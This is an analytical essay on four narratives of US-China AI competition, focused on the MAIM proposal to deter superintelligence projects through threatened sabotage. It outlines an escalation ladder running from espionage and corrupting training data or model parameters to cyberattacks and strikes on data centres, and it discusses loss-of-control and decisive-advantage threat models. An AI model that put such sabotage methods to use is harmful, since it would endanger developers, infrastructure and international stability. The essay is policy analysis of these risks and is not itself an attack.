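# Four narratives of US-China AI competition: nuclear standoff, arms race, innovation race and diffusion game

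## The four narratives and what each predicts

The United States and China build most of the world's most capable AI systems, and people have described this as a contest for the better part of a decade. Talk of a race spread in Washington after 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. American companies soon began using the idea too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that limits on facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese firms. Descriptions of the contest have since multiplied, and they conflict. Some writers see a nuclear-style standoff, some an arms race, some a race to innovate, and some a slower contest over who puts AI to use most widely. Here, a narrative is an account of who is competing, for what, and how one side wins.

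### The competitors

Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given time, and the leading American ones come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. American companies also dominate the world's computing infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *AI race shows diverging paths for China and the US*. The Chinese field is more crowded. Alvin Graylin, an Asia Society fellow who spent 35 years in the technology business in both countries, writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and MiniMax compete with one another far more than they coordinate against the United States. Most Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, while the top American developers keep theirs on company servers.

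Estimates of the capability gap, meaning how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones, vary by source. Volz and Metz (2026) report in the New York Times article *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* that the usual Western estimate is about six months. Graylin estimates two to three months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, measures the gap in performance rather than time and puts it at around 3 percent.

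The American advantage in compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, is easier to see. The American company Nvidia designs the chips most developers on both sides want, and factories in Taiwan make a large share of the world's advanced chips. Graylin places China's main alternatives, from Huawei and the manufacturer SMIC, one to two generations behind.

Neither government owns the leading developers, though each can stop them. Washington uses export controls, which require a government licence to supply listed goods or services to listed countries or users, to decide which chips and chipmaking tools reach China. In June 2026 it applied export controls to models too. The Internet Governance Project (2026) recounts that, under an executive order, the government first asked developers to volunteer up to 30 days' access to new frontier models before releasing them to other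 partners. Ten days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The department lifted the ban on 30 June. Beijing's checks are older and more routine. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin says that the Cyberspace Administration of China has examined 700 or 800 models before their release. Chinese companies also need Beijing's approval to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, even where Washington allows the sale.

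### Four descriptions of one contest

The four narratives don't seem to come from any single work. The labels group positions that different authors hold, and other groupings exist. The Internet Governance Project uses three: AI as catastrophe, AI as national race, and AI as one more stage in the digitisation of a world market. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* lists several distinct races, including one to supply the world's chips, data centres and technical standards.

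The four narratives differ in their answers to the same five questions. One is whether the contest is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses.

| Narrative | Prize | Finish line | Players | Zero-sum | Policy that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear standoff | Superintelligence and the power it gives over rivals | One | Two governments and the projects they guard | Yes for the prize, though war or loss of control would ruin both | Deterrence, secrecy, crisis talks |
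| Arms race | Military superiority | None | Armed forces and their suppliers | Largely | Build faster, deny the rival inputs |
| Innovation race | Wealth, status and security from inventing first | One per breakthrough, none final | Companies and laboratories, with states behind them | Partly | Fund the frontier, regulate lightly |
| Diffusion game | The gains from using AI widely and well | None | Firms, public services and ordinary users | No | Training, electricity, cheap models, public trust |

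**Nuclear standoff.** Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) notes that the White House now uses the word for AI in general. Below, the word keeps its older sense except when American officials use it. The narrative also depends on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes the writer Dan Wang, who traces the term to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

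If the first state to build superintelligence gains such an advantage that coming second is a defeat, each state has a reason to stop the other from finishing. One response is to try to finish first, and in 2024 a congressional commission on China proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Another is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states would deter each other from seeking sole control of superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that tried.

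The nuclear standoff narrative predicts three things. Governments would keep their leading projects secret, as they did with the bomb, so a state that lets its best developers publish model parameters is evidence against the narrative. Officials would threaten rival projects, or at least prepare to attack them. The two governments would also open crisis channels to reduce the risk of destroying each other by mistake. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see no nuclear-style secrecy yet. They also doubt that a nuclear power would attack another over what looks like harmless research, unless the rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. On their reasoning, the absence of threats today is weak evidence against the narrative, and threats should appear as evidence of self-improvement accumulates.

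**Arms race.** An arms race is a military build-up by rivals, each reacting to the other. Officials favour the phrase. In a clip that opens Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says the United States cannot lose "the AI arms race". Scholars, however, tend to agree that the competition as a whole is not an arms race, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review. Their reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology that, like electricity, has uses across the whole economy. They accept that the competition may include an arms race in military applications.

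A security dilemma usually drives an arms race: steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so the other responds in kind. The first prediction is therefore that a state's military spending on AI should react to its rival's. A rising budget is insufficient evidence of this, since budgets rise for many reasons. Lawrence Freedman, the historian of war, argues in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) that domestic pressure can lock states into competitions as firmly as real geopolitical need. Evidence of a reaction has to come from the timing of the spending or the stated reasons for it.

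The arms race narrative also predicts that each side will withhold chips, tools or materials from its rival, even when its own firms lose sales. The standoff narrative predicts this too. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes helping China's AI industry because he thinks the "critical period" for building very powerful AI will probably fall within the several years in which China lags in chips. This argument supports withholding inputs during those years, and it only makes sense if something decisive happens before they end. Someone who believes in an endless arms race would want to withhold them indefinitely. Chip controls alone therefore can't distinguish the two narratives, but officials' reasons for the controls and how long they intend to keep them might.

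An **innovation race** is a contest to invent and improve a technology first, for wealth, status and security. Senator Ted Cruz called for America to "outrace them in innovation" and spare its developers European-style rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes him as an example of how American policymakers use the race to argue against regulation.

This narrative predicts that effort should concentrate on the frontier. American spending does: CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* ties the country's growth hopes and its historic level of capital spending to frontier AI, and finds China making narrower investments in particular sectors. Speaking to the Council on Foreign Relations, Graylin put American spending at over a trillion dollars a year and Chinese spending at 50 to 80 billion. The harder prediction is that a company or country that gets there first should keep customers,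 profits or power after others have matched its model. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, takes a similar view of the two great powers, for whom he calls AI "first-past-the-post", while he thinks other countries can manage with good-enough models. Yet he also describes a "rubber-band" pattern in which open models catch up with the frontier within months. It is not obvious how both can be true, unless a few months' lead is worth a great deal.

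It is also uncertain whether the race is mainly between the US and China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage saying that the real race to human-level general AI is mainly among American companies. If so, commercial rivalry would produce the frontier spending anyway, and China would be the justification for it.

**Diffusion game.** Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use by firms, governments and people. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that power comes from the ability to deploy AI across the economy, and that China may already be years ahead in doing so. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has built a general theory of great-power competition on a similar idea.

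The diffusion game's central prediction is that adoption matters more than who invents first. A country that trails at the frontier but uses AI more widely should do at least as well in productivity and eventually in power. This narrative is the slowest of the four to test because those effects take years to measure. It also predicts that both sides can gain, with one side's progress benefiting the other, which can be tested sooner. In an example from Graylin, the American coding company Cursor improved its product with a model it presented as its own, which turned out to be a further-trained version of Kimi K2.5, released by the Chinese company Moonshot.

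China's emphasis on using AI might still be a second choice. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the different direction Chinese developers have taken to both Beijing's policy and the constraints on the industry. A developer short of chips has a strong reason to promote adoption. How Chinese developers act when they get more compute would be better evidence of what China prefers than government plans written while compute is scarce.

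A narrative can come true because officials act on it, which complicates all the tests. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that each country's spending looks like aggression to the other, so treating AI as a race creates the security dilemma it is meant to describe. Tsinghua CISS, a university centre for security studies in Beijing, also warns that defining the relationship as a race will deepen mistrust, and it favours governing shared risks separately from the competition over capabilities. If they are right, a prediction that comes true in 2026 may show only that officials believed the narrative in 2024, so the order of events matters as much as whether they happened.

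### Graylin's four races

Graylin also divides the competition into four types, but draws the boundaries differently. A simple race has one winner, the first to reach a benchmark, but in practice the lead changes monthly and brings no lasting advantage. An arms race relies on secrecy and on denying rivals access, which he thinks is hopeless for a technology as diffuse and fast-moving as AI. An innovation race has many rounds and many winners, in fields such as robotics. A platform race is an "infinite game" in which competitors try to get the world to adopt their ecosystem of models, cloud services and developers. He places the United States mostly in the simple race and the arms race, and China increasingly in the other two.

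This list does not include a nuclear standoff. Graylin treats superintelligence as the supposed finish line of the simple race, but denies that the finish line exists. His platform race resembles the diffusion game but is narrower, since a country could put AI into every factory and hospital while running on its rival's models. The platform race can also be zero-sum in a way that diffusion is not, because market shares add up to 100 percent. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, as saying that 80 percent of the world using American technology would be winning and 80 percent using Chinese technology would be losing.

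The larger difference is that Graylin defines an innovation race as having many winners. The definition used here leaves open whether being first brings lasting rewards, because that seems better settled by evidence.

His second argument about the zero-sum question comes from game theory. He says Washington behaves as if it were in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. (That game is not zero-sum either, because both players end up worse off when both refuse than when both cooperate.) He prefers the Stag Hunt as a model. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, and it feeds both for a month. Either can catch a hare alone and eat for a week, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. The game has two stable outcomes, one where both hunt the stag and one where both hunt hares. Since a month is about four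 weeks, hunting the stag is the better bet if the chance that the other hunter joins is more than roughly one in four. Cooperation then depends on each hunter trusting the other to join, and talking helps.

An essay in Fortune (2026) also uses the Stag Hunt, but its stag is the prevention of dangerous mistakes together with the gains from trade. Graylin's stag is superintelligence, which he wants the two countries to pursue jointly and later. Unlike Fortune's version, his assumes away the point in dispute, which is whether one country could build superintelligence alone and then dictate terms to the other. Anyone who believes in decisive strategic advantage thinks it could, and so sees a different game. Graylin concedes part of this when he says the commercial contest is closer to a repeated Stag Hunt and the national security contest closer to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

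### Whether there is a finish line

Of the four narratives, only the nuclear standoff needs a finish line. Arbel and Tokson, two law professors writing for Lawfare, argue that there isn't one. The space race ended when Americans stood on the Moon, but they describe military AI as an accumulation of dangerous capabilities with no such moment. They say a country could win for good only by conquering its competitor, destroying its capacity for AI research, or threatening it into permanent submission, though nobody in Washington defines winning this way.

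Their second argument is that knowledge leaks. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it revealed little about the method, but the release proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. A leader who speeds up may therefore speed up the follower too. They admit that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted decades, because these technologies depend on factories and on skills that nobody can write down. In commerce, they see few network effects (people staying with a service because everybody else uses it), so a first mover in AI has little to hold customers with.

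The obvious objection to their view is that an AI system that improves itself could compound a small lead into a huge one. They reply that this requires exponential returns, and so far each further step in performance has taken a multiple of the computing used for the previous one. Hardware and electricity will also limit self-improvement.

Arbel and Tokson make a different argument about superintelligence. They accept that its strategic advantages could be enormous, but object that building it before anyone can make it safe would be reckless, "a race toward a brick wall". They may well be right, but that danger has no bearing on whether the race has a finish line.

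The most direct case that AI could be decisive comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". In his account, AI first reaches the level of a capable human researcher. Many copies of it then do AI research, each generation building a better one, until the result far outstrips everyone, including a rival who was only slightly behind at the start. Rendall and colleagues oppose racing but take the possibility seriously. They cite fears that such a system could find and destroy a rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence.

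A simple calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose China stays six months behind throughout, and that capability could be measured on an agreed scale, though none exists. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower; if it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. Arbel and Tokson expect competitors to catch up soon after their own systems start improving themselves. But if capability kept doubling every month, the follower would stay six months and a factor of 64 behind until growth slowed. Their argument therefore depends on the bottlenecks in hardware and power arriving early, and on leaks, which could shorten the six months.

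In the letter that the Lowy Institute quotes, Wang is sceptical for a similar reason. He thinks Chinese developers would probably reach superintelligence soon after American ones, so an American advantage would not last unless it was decisive at once, just as the American monopoly on the atomic bomb ended after four years. Graylin adds that an American military system can need more than twelve months of certification before it may handle secret material, so a lead measured in months could end before certification is finished. A government that believed it was about to win would presumably skip certification, but it would then be deploying an untested superintelligence.

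Sam Roggeveen, who wrote the Lowy Institute piece, argues that the importance of being first depends on the politics. Being first to the bomb mattered enormously in the Second World War, when the states involved were trying to destroy each other. It is less clear that coming second, third or fourth mattered much in the Cold War. By that standard, AI competition has a finish line only if AI produces a weapon that surpasses nuclear ones and the rivals are in a struggle in which the winner would use it.

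Neither condition holds today, and experts disagree about whether the weapon is possible. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues compare such speculation to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. They add that even an unjustified fear of being disarmed can be dangerous, because a government that holds it may shoot early in a crisis.

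## The proposal to deter superintelligence projects by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the fullest statement of the nuclear standoff narrative and introduced the idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. The paper predicts that a state will sabotage a rival's project if it sees the rival approaching sole control of superintelligence, and says the great powers can already do this to each other. It also recommends that governments keep their projects vulnerable to sabotage and agree on rules for it, which someone who accepts the forecast could still consider reckless.

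### Why a state would fear a rival's monopoly

The argument starts with two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" can overpower its rivals in most ways, perhaps with a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure all at once, but their nuclear weapons still deter it. A state with a "strategic monopoly", which is the same thing as a decisive strategic advantage, can defeat those weapons too. Hendrycks and colleagues list inventions that might produce a strategic monopoly, including a "fog of war machine" that would hide an attacker's intentions behind elaborate AI-made deceptions. They put more weight on speed, since the owner of superintelligence would develop every later weapon faster than anyone else.

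Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, argues that a decisive advantage depends on the gap between two states' capabilities, so reaching superintelligence a week before China would not by itself give the United States one. Delaney also separates a decisive advantage, with which a state is almost sure to get its way, from an overwhelming one, with which it gets its way while losing almost nothing. An America with only a decisive advantage might leave China alone, because it could still lose some cities or the gains from trade in a confrontation. But Beijing could hardly rely on that restraint. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, similarly argue that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia.

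The expected route to a monopoly is the one Aschenbrenner described, in which AI systems take over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues call this an intelligence recursion. They imagine one AI researcher that works 100 times faster than a human, copied 10,000 times. Multiplying the two gives the equivalent of a million people, but they assume a much smaller effect. Even if overall progress were only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

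They also think that a state running such a process at full speed would probably lose control of it. The rival is therefore in danger whether the project succeeds or fails, and a promise of peaceful use would not protect it from an accident. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton put the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would accept a risk above ten percent if the alternative was to come second.

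Their historical evidence is less convincing. They recall that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. These examples show that fear of a rising rival can make leaders consider attacking. But nobody attacked either country, and both built nuclear weapons.

The paper rejects three other strategies. Leaving developers and chip exports unregulated would arm terrorists and rivals. A voluntary moratorium would fail because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid, and nobody could verify compliance. An American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would be visible from space, would need many Chinese researchers, and would give China a strong reason to attack it before it finished.

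### From espionage to missiles

The threatened state would not begin with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder, a sequence of increasingly severe actions that gives the other side a chance to stop at each step:

1. **Espionage.** Agents read a developer's internal messages and break into its employees' phones. At most companies, one undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough.
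2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders or hackers corrupt the training data or the model's parameters, or make chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so the developer may blame a bug.
3. **Overt cyberattack.** Hackers delete code or disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. **Physical attack.** The state strikes data centres or the power plants that feed them. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is probably unnecessary.
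5. **Broader hostilities.** The state attacks many data centres at once, or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that MAIM is the default because states have no quick way to escape it. No current defence can protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long, push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and leave the site exposed to saboteurs during construction. On this view, deterrence can work without a treaty as long as states all recognise that the projects are vulnerable.

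To keep the deterrence stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want an understanding that neither side will fortify its AI projects. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1972, when they limited missile defences so that neither could hope to survive a nuclear war it had started. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to make the escalation ladder public knowledge, put data centres far from cities, and let inspectors in. Some inspectors could be AI systems that report only whether a site complies, without revealing the developer's secrets.

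MAIM resembles Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD) less than its name suggests. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, whereas MAIM threatens an attack on a rival that has only done research. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that this reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference, but they compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme and say critics should judge it on its own merits. That seems fair, but it also means that the long nuclear peace is not evidence that MAIM would work.

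The proposal pairs deterrence with two other policies, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation is aimed at terrorists and small hostile states, which threats might not restrain. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, using licences, inspections and firmware that lets a chip report which country it is in. Developers would protect model parameters from theft and train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Competitiveness means making advanced chips and drones at home, so that a crisis over Taiwan can't cut off the supply, and using AI in the economy and the armed forces.

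These policies conflict. Security that keeps a model from terrorists also keeps it from a rival's spies, and MAIM depends on those spies. Delaney's list of what a supporter of MAIM should want includes not building the highest grade of cybersecurity. Hendrycks and Khoja count fragile supply chains among the reasons sabotage would work, so each new chip factory on American soil also makes the United States a little harder to deter.

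### When sabotage pays

A short inequality can express the choice facing the threatened state, though Hendrycks and colleagues make their case in words. Let p be the chance that the rival's project succeeds, L the loss if it does, and e the chance that sabotage stops it. Sabotage costs C to carry out and has a chance q of causing a wider conflict, which would bring a loss of E.

A state that does nothing expects to lose p·L. A state that attacks expects to lose (1 − e)·p·L, because the sabotage may fail, plus C + q·E. Attacking is the better choice when

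e·p·L > C + q·E

Suppose, purely for illustration, that e = 0.5, L = 100, C = 2, q = 0.1 and E = 100. The right-hand side is 12. If the rival's project has a 20 percent chance of success, the left-hand side is 10 and the state holds back. If the chance is 40 percent, the left-hand side is 20 and the state attacks. The tipping point is p = 0.24, and it shifts a lot when one of the other guesses changes.

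| Change to the illustrative numbers | State attacks when p is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.24 |
| Loss from the rival's success doubles (L = 200) | 0.12 |
| Chance of escalation doubles (q = 0.2) | 0.44 |
| Sabotage half as likely to work (e = 0.25) | 0.48 |
| Sabotage rarely works (e = 0.1) | Never |

No intelligence agency could estimate p closely enough for this to be reassuring. Suppose half its analysts say 0.15 and half say 0.35. The average is 0.25, just enough for an attack, and one calming report would bring it below the threshold. The rival is in an even worse position because it has to guess what the other government believes about its project. A rumour could trigger an attack even if the project had not changed.

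Uncertainty also affects when to attack. Suppose p is 0.3 today, and in six months the state will learn whether it is 0.6 or zero, with even odds. Attacking now is worth 15 − 12 = 3. If sabotage will work as well later, waiting is worth 9 on average, because half the time the state attacks and gains 30 − 12 = 18, and half the time it learns that it has no need to attack. But if the project will be harder to stop by then, so that e falls to 0.2, a later attack will gain nothing (12 − 12), and the state should attack now despite its poor information. Fast AI progress and fortified data centres both reduce e over time, which is a good reason to take the fortification problem seriously.

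Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, describes a more dangerous spiral in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Each side fears that the other suspects it of being close to superintelligence and will therefore attack, so each wants to attack first. A nuclear first strike might destroy the weapons the other side would use to retaliate, but destroying a data centre would leave its hackers and missiles in place. The spiral should therefore be weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons, unless the data centre is already running the system that would win the war.

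The inequality shows when a state would attack, but not whether the threat of attack would deter anyone. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether it would. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme has been sabotaged. If e is 0.5, the state does better to keep going, because a project under attack still has half its original chance of success and a cancelled one has none. The threat works only if defying it leaves the state worse off in some other way, such as by wasting billions or risking war.

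Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to divert money from research to protect its project, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also doubt that any state would keep racing if it expected such a response. The first part of this reply is sound, but slowing a rival down and learning about it falls short of deterring it.

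### Four objections and the replies to them

**Progress is hard to observe.** Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but Arnold thinks better algorithms matter as much and are hard to see from outside. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A government might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project and attack, or it might miss a new model design and do nothing. Arnold expects China to find it easier to monitor its rival's progress because American laboratories have poor security, though Chinese developers reveal a good deal by publishing their models.

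Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM at least gives states a reason to accept inspections. They also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to notice it. They are right that the danger exists without MAIM, but a doctrine of attacking on suspicion makes the consequences of every mistake worse.

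David Abecassis, writing in a personal capacity in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), argues that the plan for inspections is circular. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on the dangers of superintelligence.) States are supposed to secure inspections by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects, but without inspections they can't tell which projects are dangerous. They could instead threaten ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, but that would mean starting at the top of the escalation ladder.

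**The red lines are vague.** Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that AI research advances in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack, whereas a nuclear strike is unmistakable. Hendrycks proposes drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do fully automated AI research. Abecassis replies that the share of research done by AI rises smoothly. A model built to be good at programming will also be good at AI research, whatever its developer intended.

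Hendrycks and Khoja argue that vague red lines can deter too. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has brought down the power grid. Wildeford and Delaney use similar evidence to reach the opposite conclusion. The 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a damaging cyberattack, so China would risk nuclear war by attacking an American data centre. If American ambiguity deters attacks on the grid, it presumably also deters attacks on data centres, which would weaken the Chinese threat of sabotage that MAIM relies on.

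A vague threat is also better suited to protecting the power grid than to restraining AI research. An attacker has to decide to hit the grid and can stay safe by leaving it alone, whereas AI developers do research every day and could cross an unmarked line without anyone deciding to. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres, which outsiders can see. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a later paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances by agreement while keeping today's safe applications available.

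**Sabotage causes only short delays.** Developers track a model's performance closely during training. If someone corrupts the model, the developers can go back to an earlier version and lose only the work done since then. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides down but didn't stop them.

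The reply is that delay may be enough, because Hendrycks and Khoja hope only to hold off dangerous projects for some years, until states can build something more reliable. How much a delay helps depends on how far ahead the target is. If the usual Western estimate of a six-month American lead is right, a six-month delay would erase it, provided China kept working. The same delay would do little to a project two years ahead. Sabotage is therefore most useful when the race is close, which is also when the leader is least likely to have a decisive advantage.

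**Software can be copied and dispersed.** Wildeford and Delaney note that a state can rebuild destroyed data centres, move training to other sites, or spread it over many small ones. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. The dispute is partly about what an attacker would need to destroy, since stopping one training run might take a few strikes but stopping a country's AI industry could take hundreds.

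Easy copying weakens the case for MAIM mainly by making sabotage less necessary. If China can steal an American model, an American monopoly is harder to keep and China has less reason to attack. A commenter defending the paper under Wildeford and Delaney's essay counts theft as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap. But China would still need chips to run the stolen model, and Delaney thinks it might have too few to compete even with the same software. Dispersal, which makes sabotage less likely to work, seems a more serious problem for MAIM.

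### Fortify the data centres or leave them exposed

Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to stay vulnerable, but critics of their proposal favour resilience. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its data centres, so that nobody is tempted to strike first, and to promise not to attack China's. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience, and would neither try to win the race nor restrict its pace.

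This reflects a disagreement about how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment allows one state to dominate. In that case, a well-protected data centre would threaten nobody and would make a surprise attack pointless. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could carry one state far ahead of the rest. A rival would then see a fortified project as preparation for conquest and would have to act before its defences were complete.

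Delaney estimates how likely the forecast is to come true, taking China as the state that feels threatened. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose its great-power status, or its government, if only America has superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months. If it succeeds, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. Lowering each figure by ten points gives 15 percent, and raising each by ten gives 39 percent, so the estimate is not very reliable. It is more useful for showing which conditions must all hold for the forecast to come true. A 25 percent chance would still be high enough for governments to prepare for that outcome.

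### What nuclear history can teach

Critics of MAIM tend to list the ways AI differs from nuclear weapons. Sophia Hatz reviewed 43 works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* and found the same differences throughout the literature: AI is software, private companies dominate its development, outsiders struggle to verify what anyone is doing, and no event has produced the kind of agreement about the danger that followed Hiroshima. Her main conclusion, though, is that the comparison can be useful without a close match. It gives researchers a vocabulary for deterrence and stability, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and provides examples of what to avoid.

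Two of the works she reviews bear directly on MAIM. The philosopher Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that the key ideas would leak even under security as tight as at Los Alamos, leaving rivals close behind. This counts against a lasting monopoly. Boudreaux and colleagues compared the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, with the later Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to lock in America's lead. The treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

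That history gives some support to Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that mutual vulnerability can lead to agreement. It also suggests the vulnerability has to be obvious to both governments. Everyone could see what a hydrogen bomb did, but no government has seen a superintelligence or watched another state use sabotage to stop one.

### Whether any state has made the threat

No writer on either side of this debate cites a government that has threatened to sabotage a rival's AI project. Abecassis asked in April 2025 why there had been no threats or sabotage beyond export controls. In early 2026, Mazarr thought that neither country was reasoning this way. American officials assumed they were ahead and would stay ahead. Chinese experts, according to most reports, saw a gradual contest in which spreading AI through the economy mattered as much as having the best model.

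The nearest thing to a threat came in September 2026, when, according to *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026), China's state security minister wrote that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. MAIM starts from such complaints about danger from a rival's AI, but the minister mentioned no red line and no consequence for crossing one.

Hendrycks and Khoja, who support MAIM, attribute the silence to norms that they expect to change as officials grasp what superintelligence could do. They note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Governments may also be preparing in secret, since intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rival technology and plan attacks on it. Secret preparation could make an attack possible, but it can't deter anyone who doesn't know about it. By the paper's own account, each side's readiness to sabotage has to be common knowledge,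 and so far it isn't. At the end of 2026, MAIM is a proposal for how states might behave. The claim that it already describes their situation is at best half true, because the projects are vulnerable but no government has threatened to sabotage them.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Much of the fear behind MAIM depends on one actor being able to hold a strategic discovery alone. That assumption met an unusually direct test on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics to withstand attack by quantum computers.

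The companies told the US government about the discoveries and consulted it on what to reveal. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. Three federal bodies had already announced on 2 December that "American SI companies have disclosed discoveries", using SI for super intelligence in the government's new, broad sense. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, the National Security Agency, one of the three, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information.

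A government might want to keep this kind of finding secret, since it could expose a rival's communications. Yet two competing companies reached such findings within the same few months. They presumably worked with similar chips and published research, and a third laboratory with the same means could do the same. The companies seem to expect this, since they point out that "American labs are not the only research labs." The announcement may help other researchers, who now know there is something to find, as they did after OpenAI's first reasoning model.

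The Chinese government, however, may see the two companies as a single actor, because both are American and both reported the discovery to the US government. If no Chinese laboratory has made the same discovery, the US government had a secret advantage for some weeks or months. Two discoveries in one country are therefore good evidence against a monopoly by one company, but much weaker evidence against a monopoly by one state.

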